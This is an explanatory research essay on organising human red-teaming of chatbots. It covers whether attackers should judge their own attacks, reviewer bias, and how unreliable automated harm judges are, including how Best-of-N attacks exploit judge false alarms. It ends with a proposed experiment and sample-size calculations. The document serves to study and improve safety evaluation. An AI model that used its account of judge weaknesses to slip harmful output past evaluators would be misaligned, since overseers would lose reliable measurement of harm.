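In a study by Weidinger and colleagues, attackers gave a first verdict on their own conversations. Two other people then rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings in writing. If their ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read the conversation and both explanations and added another rating. The researchers kept all three ratings.

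This arrangement stops attackers from influencing the final verdict on their own attacks, but they still bring their habits to reviewing other people's conversations. Most reviewers had probably attacked the chatbot too, so their agreement isn't evidence that they were unbiased.

The third person may also miss some disputes over whether a rule was broken. If the line between breaking and following a rule lies in the middle of the scale, a 2 and a 3 are opposite verdicts, but they are only one point apart, so no third person sees them. Such pairs are most likely in borderline cases, where a shift in the harm threshold matters most.

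The cost is considerable. Conversations averaged about 16 turns, and two readers for each of them means 16,720 readings before anyone settles a disagreement.

The project also shows that the choice of reviewer can matter for reasons unrelated to attacking. When an attack targeted a demographic group, Weidinger and colleagues tried to give the conversation to reviewers from that group. These reviewers said the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of cases, compared with 30% for reviewers from outside the group (p = 0.01). The two sets of reviewers may have read different conversations, which could explain part of the gap.

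If the attackers belong to the targeted group and the new reviewers don't, separating the jobs may reduce the number of reported violations because the reviewers fail to recognise an insult. A developer could easily mistake this drop for a sign that the reviewers are less suspicious than the attackers were.

### Reviewing only the claimed successes

In a cheaper arrangement used by Scale AI, an attacker had up to 30 minutes to make a model carry out a harmful request, then rated the attempt as failed, partially successful or fully successful. After a partial success, a second attacker started again without seeing the first attempt.

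A reviewer checked only the attacks that an attacker had called fully successful. If the reviewer rejected one, a third attacker tried, and another reviewer checked any success. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged the attacks that the reviewers had approved and accepted 88% to 94% of them, depending on the model under attack.

These steps suited the project, which aimed to show that people could break defences that had withstood automated attacks. Counting a failed attack as a success would have undermined that claim, while missing a real success only made it more cautious. Li and colleagues describe their final success rates as a conservative lower bound.

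The same steps would work less well for a developer who planned to train on the verdicts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attacks succeed. Attackers recognise 80 of them and also claim success in 45 of the 900 failures. A perfect reviewer reads the 125 claims and rejects the 45 false ones. The measured success rate falls from 12.5% to 8%, but the true rate is 10%. As in the Facebook projects, checking only the claims can correct for suspicion but not for leniency, because the reviewer never sees the 20 successes that the attackers missed.

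To find all 20 missed successes, the developer would have to read all 875 supposed failures. A random sample of 200 would contain about five of them, enough to show that attackers are missing some. The reviewer would read 325 conversations in total instead of 1,000.

Li and colleagues used this kind of sample to check GPT-4o's judgments of automated attacks. People read 100 randomly chosen responses that GPT-4o had labeled harmless and agreed that all of them were. The same check would work for human attackers.

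### How common is separation?

Attackers often help judge their own attacks. Feffer and colleagues found that human red-teamers were most commonly asked to write prompts, and that some were also asked to review the output. Automated systems were more likely to give each program a single role.

Their review doesn't give a reliable percentage of exercises that had different people attack and rate. Its appendix lists 17 of the 38 exercises with human attackers under prompting and four under evaluation, but some of those under prompting also asked attackers to judge responses.

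Feffer and colleagues analysed the instructions for five exercises in detail. They chose the five for their variety, so the sample does not show how common each arrangement is. Under the instructions from Anthropic, Meta and the Korean university KAIST, attackers also did some reviewing. Meta's attackers, for example, had to mark whether each response would be acceptable in a friendly conversation with a stranger. In a competition that involved the UK AI Security Institute, the organisers reviewed the results. In the fifth exercise, cybersecurity professionals attacked computer systems and worked with the administrators to fix them.

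In academic research, the people who judge attacks are often close to the people who designed them. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or use red-teaming datasets. Eight used some human evaluation. One hired workers on Mechanical Turk, while others relied on students or collaborators from their own institution or research team. Most interviewees reported no particular criteria for choosing evaluators.

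A colleague who judges a new attack method may want it to work, even if they didn't type the prompts. That preference could inflate the success rate, as suspicion could, though it differs from the psychological effects of attacking.

Only three of the 22 interviewees worked in industry, so the study provides little evidence about how large developers organise their workers. The study is also about judging attacks, and it is even less clear how often the same people go on to rate ordinary responses, because developers' public documents typically don't include this information.

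### Automated judges

Many researchers avoid the question by having a program judge the attacks, mainly because there are often too many for people to read. One interviewee told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues about a competition that produced more than two million chats. Most interviewees still trusted human judgment more than a program's.

Unlike Marta, a program that starts afresh with each conversation cannot carry a mood or a habit from one to the next. It also spares a person from reading the text, but it can make consistent errors of its own.

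*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests automated judges against human labels. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four models and used one judge to select responses that looked harmful. People then reviewed 6,642 of these and labelled only 1,437 (about 22%) as harmful.

The researchers next tested four other judges on an equal mix of harmful and harmless responses, and the judges did little better than chance. For responses from the model Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers also measured how often the judge JailJudge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one. This happened between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, while random guessing would give 50%.

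These results exaggerate how badly automated judges perform overall. Every response in the test had already fooled or convinced one judge, so the test left out the plain refusals that judges classify easily. The four judges were also older open-weight models, and newer ones may do better.

Adding more judges did not solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes. When the other three judges were all wrong about a response, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%. A developer would have the same problem with a panel of human reviewers who had all spent the morning attacking the model.

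Automated attacks can also be biased toward apparent success, much like a human attacker with a stake in the outcome. In an attack called Best-of-N, a program tries slightly altered versions of a request, up to 10,000 times in this study, and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. With so many attempts, it will eventually find a harmless response that the judge mistakes for a harmful one. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

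An automated setup can separate the two jobs by using one judge's scores to guide the attack and a different judge for the final verdict. This should help, but less than it seems, because a response that fools one judge will often fool another.

Replacing human raters with automated judges may not remove a bias towards refusals either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an experiment in which starting a response with an apology shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Refusals often begin with an apology, so a judge like this could favour them even if it had never attacked a model.

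Programs seem most useful for sorting responses. In the project by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o flagged 630 responses to automated attacks as harmful, and people confirmed 464 (74%). It appeared to miss very little, so people could concentrate on the flagged responses. It was more likely to miss harm in long conversations with human attackers, so the researchers used it there only after people had judged the responses.

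### What each arrangement would fix

The table compares the arrangements by which possible sources of bias they leave in place.

| Who judges | Stake in their own attack | Habits from attacking | Effects of reading harmful text | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker, as with Sparrow | Remains | Remain | Remain | No independent check |
| Another attacker, as in the project by Weidinger and colleagues | Removed | Remain | Remain | May miss the attacker's intent |
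| A reviewer who never attacks | Removed | Removed | Remain | Has less experience of how the model fails |
| A rater who reads only ordinary conversations | Removed | Removed | Removed | May not recognise a broken rule |
| A program | Can return if its scores guide the attack | Removed | Removed | Makes consistent errors on difficult cases |

Someone has to read harmful text to judge an attack, so changing which people review attacks can't remove the effects of exposure from their verdicts. But a developer can assign ordinary preference rating to people who have neither attacked a model nor reviewed attacks. If Marta moved from attacking to reviewing attacks and then rated ordinary conversations, she would still have been exposed to harmful text.

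How much separating the two roles would improve a model depends on what share of the ratings come from attackers. If attackers supplied a tenth of the ratings and all had the bias towards refusals from the cleaning-products example, the share of choices favouring the explanation would fall only from 70% to about 68%.

Separating attackers from raters would matter most in a small workforce. A bias shared by a core group as small as Anthropic's early one would carry over almost fully to the preference model. But separation would also have its greatest drawback there. If a developer divided 30 workers into two groups of 15, each rater's tastes would have twice as much influence on the ratings.

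Full separation could also be harder on the attackers, because they could no longer switch to ordinary helpfulness work for relief, as Anthropic's attackers could. They could instead write ordinary requests and leave the rating to other people, which would give them a rest from harmful text and keep their judgments out of the preference data.

A developer that can't afford separate groups could change the order of the work at almost no cost. Marta could rate ordinary conversations in the morning and attack in the afternoon, so that she has a night's sleep between her last attack and her next rating. This would help only if the effects of attacking fade overnight, which nobody has tested.

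A developer with a limited number of separate raters should give them the borderline requests first, because a bias towards refusals would do the most damage there. Raters who don't know the rules are also most likely to choose a rule-breaking response on borderline requests, so the best raters for these requests are people who have studied the rules and never attacked the model.

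## How could the effect be measured?

A direct test would randomly assign people to attack a chatbot, read other people's attacks, chat normally or do nothing, and then have everyone rate the same pairs of responses. With about 52 people in each group, it could detect a rise from 30% to 40% in how often they choose refusals. No published study seems to have done this. Anthropic's public data can't replace such a test because they don't show which worker made each preference rating.

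### The closest experiments so far

Searches of the preprint server arXiv for work since 2024 found no experiment that randomly assigned people to attack a model and then measured how they rated unrelated responses. The searches covered attackers' later ratings, red-teaming and trust, attacking chatbots as a form of AI education, and carryover between labelling tasks. An experiment of this kind could still exist in a psychology journal or a company's files.

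Experiments on preference ratings have instead changed what raters know or how researchers word the question. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), for example, describes an experiment in which groups with the same training got differently worded questions. The simulated driving experiment by Dandekar and colleagues is closer to Marta's case, although its participants only watched a car. If we paired a person who saw the crash with one who saw the good driving, the first would be more cautious in about 66% of pairs, ignoring ties.

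The best evidence on playing an adversarial role comes from research on misinformation. In the online game Bad News, players spread false stories to win followers, using tricks such as impersonation and conspiracy theories. The designers hope players will then recognise these tricks elsewhere.

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 353 Canadian students to play either Bad News or Tetris. The students rated the truth of 32 tweets before and after playing. Bad News made players more suspicious without making them any better at telling true tweets from false ones. It lowered their belief in false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and in true tweets by 0.51.

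Other studies have had different results. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, tested 150 Indian adults and found no reliable change in suspicion or accuracy, though each of their tests had only two true headlines. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos of this kind improved accuracy. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, quotes them as saying this happened "without inducing response bias". One of Simchon's co-authors, Sander van der Linden, helped create Bad News. Their result is also an average over many games and videos, so one game could still make some players more suspicious.

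Bad News also teaches players about the tricks, so the Tetris comparison can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of the lessons. Playing may not be necessary. *Game-based inoculation versus graphic-based inoculation to combat misinformation* reports that people who played a game and people who only studied graphics both found misinformation less credible afterwards.

*Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* describes a better way to isolate the effect of the role. Both versions of its game teach the same four tricks, but the player fights the people spreading misinformation in one and joins them in the other.

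### Four groups and what they would isolate

An experiment on attackers should similarly separate the effect of attacking from the effect of reading harmful text. Each person in the reading group would read all of one attacker's conversations, in the same order. Both people would then have seen the same harmful text, but only the attacker would have tried to produce it.

| Comparison | What it would show |
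|---|---|
| Attacking and reading attacks | The effect of playing the attacker |
| Reading attacks and chatting normally | Mainly the effect of seeing harmful text |
| Chatting normally and doing nothing | The effect of using the chatbot |
| Attacking and chatting normally | The overall difference between an attacker and an ordinary user |

Unlike readers, attackers also type and make choices, so some of the gap between the two groups could come from being active. Researchers could check this by replacing the group that does nothing with one that reads ordinary chats. If the gap between attacking and reading attacks were larger than the gap between chatting and reading chats, the extra gap would probably come from the attacker's aim.

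A study that compares people's views before and after an attack would also need a control group, because their views might change even without the attack. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a language model in training and 133 did a control activity. Trust in AI fell by 0.43 points among the role-players and by 0.37 points in the control group.

The main measure should be ratings of actual responses. A survey about trust could miss the effect, as the warning experiment by Elangovan and colleagues suggests.

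The experiment should also vary whether the attacks succeed. Researchers could do this without changing the underlying model by adapting a method from Anthropic's red-teaming project. In one version of that project's chatbot, the model produced 16 responses, a preference model scored them, and the attacker saw only the two least harmful. Researchers could show half the attackers those two and the other half the two most harmful. They should assign attackers to chatbots at random and not tell them which one they have, as Ganguli and colleagues did.

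This comparison would test two explanations that make opposite predictions. Attackers who succeeded should be more suspicious afterwards if the chatbot's failure matters most, but more lenient if exposure to harmful text matters most.

The number of attacks may also matter. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), which has people label a figure of speech in research papers, proposes varying how many examples they see before the ones that count toward the results. Researchers could similarly have some people attack the model five times and others 30 times.

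Attackers would also need protection. Five of the 20 participants in the study by Kim and colleagues reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. Before random assignment, everyone should agree to attack a chatbot if asked, and attackers should be free to stop. If many attackers quit, though, those who remain may be the least sensitive, so researchers would have to report how many people left each group.

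### Ratings that separate the possible biases

Everyone would rate the same fixed pairs of responses, so differences between the groups could not come from the prompts or the chatbot. In some pairs, the prompt would be a harmless request that sounds dangerous, such as the question about the padlock, and the responses would be a useful answer and a refusal. In others, one response would be harmful but sound mild, and the other would be safe and useful, like the threat to the flatmate and the firm reminder. Neither response in this second kind of pair should be a refusal, so that a rater who likes refusals would not have one to choose.

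People would label each response harmful or harmless only after making all their choices, because asking them about harm earlier could influence those choices.

| Change in the rater | Refusals chosen for harmless requests | Useful answers labelled harmful | Mild-sounding harmful responses chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | More | More | Fewer |
| Leniency | Fewer | Fewer | More |
| Preference for refusals | More | No change | No change |
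| Carelessness | More | More | More |

The table includes carelessness because attacking may tire people. Suppose raters normally choose the refusal 30% of the time. If they became so tired that they flipped a quarter of their choices, they would choose it 40% of the time, which would look like a new preference for refusals. But they would also choose harmful responses more often, which a suspicious rater would avoid.

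Experts should agree beforehand on which responses are harmful, because a change in ratings isn't always a mistake. In simulations, Dandekar and colleagues found that training generally worked best when raters' beliefs about an agent matched its real abilities. If Marta learned something true about the chatbot that morning, extra caution might improve some of her ratings, but it would not justify rejecting a useful answer that experts had judged harmless.

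Existing labels would be a poor substitute for the experts. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people rated responses from Anthropic's public preference data and agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

Researchers also can't rely on asking attackers whether their judgment has changed. In 200 cases, Wu showed people the response they had rejected, told them they had chosen it and asked why. They didn't notice the switch 91% of the time, and some praised the response they had rejected. People who don't notice a reversed choice are unlikely to notice a small drift in their standards.

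### How many people it would take

Suppose people who have only read attacks choose the refusal for 30% of the harmless requests, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 40% among attackers. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of finding a real effect, which gives the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

judgments per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

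This calculation assumes that every judgment is independent, but one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. If each person makes 20 judgments with a correlation of 0.1, the researchers must multiply the required number of judgments by 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. They would then need about 1,024 judgments per group, which means 52 people in each group and 208 in all four.

The correlation of 0.1 is a guess, and the number of people depends heavily on it and on the size of the effect.

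| Rise in refusals chosen | People per group if the correlation is 0.1 | People per group if it is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| From 30% to 40% | 52 | 119 |
| From 30% to 35% | 200 | 461 |

Asking each person for more judgments helps only a little. With 40 judgments each and a correlation of 0.1, the experiment would still need 44 people per group.

In the preference formula, a rise from 30% to 40% corresponds to a bias of about 0.44 points, less than half of the one-point bias that reversed the preference in the cleaning-products example. The experiment could therefore detect a bias too small to reverse that preference. To detect a difference of the same size in the role's effect between a chatbot that gives in and one that resists, the researchers would need twice as many people per group.

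Researchers would also have to recruit extra people. Dandekar and colleagues kept only 146 of their 259 participants after checking attention and data quality. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 370 people to get 208 usable participants.

### Inconsistent raters and delayed effects

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides the best recent figure for ordinary inconsistency. When people judged the same comparisons again after three days, they agreed with their earlier choices 68% of the time. They repeated 74% of their strong preferences but only 59% of their slight ones. The sample was small, so the 68% figure has a margin of error of at least 11 points. The comparisons also concerned chatbots' use of personal memories, and raters may be more or less consistent about safety.

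*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a comparable figure for a different task. Annotators judging how similar two responses were gave exactly the same overall rating in 16 of 24 repeats.

We would expect an agreement rate of 68% if people picked their usual favourite 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Such noise makes a real change look smaller. If the share of pairs in which people usually favour the refusal rose from 17% to 33%, the share in which they actually chose it would rise only from 30% to 40%. The sample size above already allows for this, because it is based on the choices people actually make. But with this much noise, a ten-point rise in those choices would mean that underlying preferences had shifted by about 17 points.

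Researchers should have participants repeat their ratings the next morning and again a week later, to find out whether a night's sleep is enough of a break. Every group should do this, since people would change some of their answers anyway.

If the later sessions use new pairs, half of the participants should get the two sets in the opposite order. In an Indian study of 1,002 people, the game Bad News seemed to make players better at spotting fake headlines, but everyone saw one set of headlines before playing and another afterwards. Seabrooke and colleagues used the same headlines, swapped the sets for about half of their participants and found no improvement. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* also reports that, after the game, people found the real news in one set less accurate and in another set more accurate.

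### What existing data could show

A cheaper study would compare the ordinary ratings of workers who had attacked a model with those of workers who had not. This requires a dataset that shows who made each rating and whether that person had already attacked a model. Anthropic has published its red-teaming data and its preference data. The red-teaming file has an anonymous number for each attacker, but the preference files contain only the chosen and rejected texts, so they don't show who made each rating.

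Researchers could probably identify who made many of the harmlessness comparisons by matching the texts to the red-teaming file, because those comparisons came from attacks on a model that also appears there. But they have no similar way to identify who made the helpfulness comparisons, which are the ones that matter here. The red-teaming file also lists no dates, so it doesn't show whether an attacker's self-ratings changed with experience.

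Self-selection would be a problem even with complete records. Anthropic's attackers decided how many tasks to do, and about 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Suppose 50 lenient workers choose refusals 20% of the time, 50 cautious workers choose them 40% of the time, and attacking changes nobody. If 40 of the lenient workers and 10 of the cautious ones keep attacking, those who stay will choose refusals 24% of the time and those who leave 36%. Attacking would appear to have made people more lenient, and the 12-point gap would be larger than the one the experiment is designed to detect.

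Comparing each worker's ratings on different days would control for lasting differences between people, but not for their reasons for switching tasks. If a worker switches to ordinary ratings on days when the attacks have upset her, her mood will affect the comparison.

Preference models are unlikely to reveal the problem either. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels at random, a preference model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. A consistent bias might have a clearer effect, but a developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss it.

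A developer whose workers already do both jobs could avoid self-selection by randomising the order of their tasks. Each worker would rate a few borderline pairs before attacking the model on some days and after attacking it on others. DeepMind could have done this in the project by Weidinger and colleagues, where most people both attacked and reviewed.

This test would need far fewer people because it would compare each worker's ratings before and after attacking. Under the same assumptions, and if attacking affected everyone about equally, it would take about 318 judgments before attacking and 318 after. A group of 30 workers, the size of Anthropic's early core group, could provide these if each person rated 11 borderline pairs in each condition.
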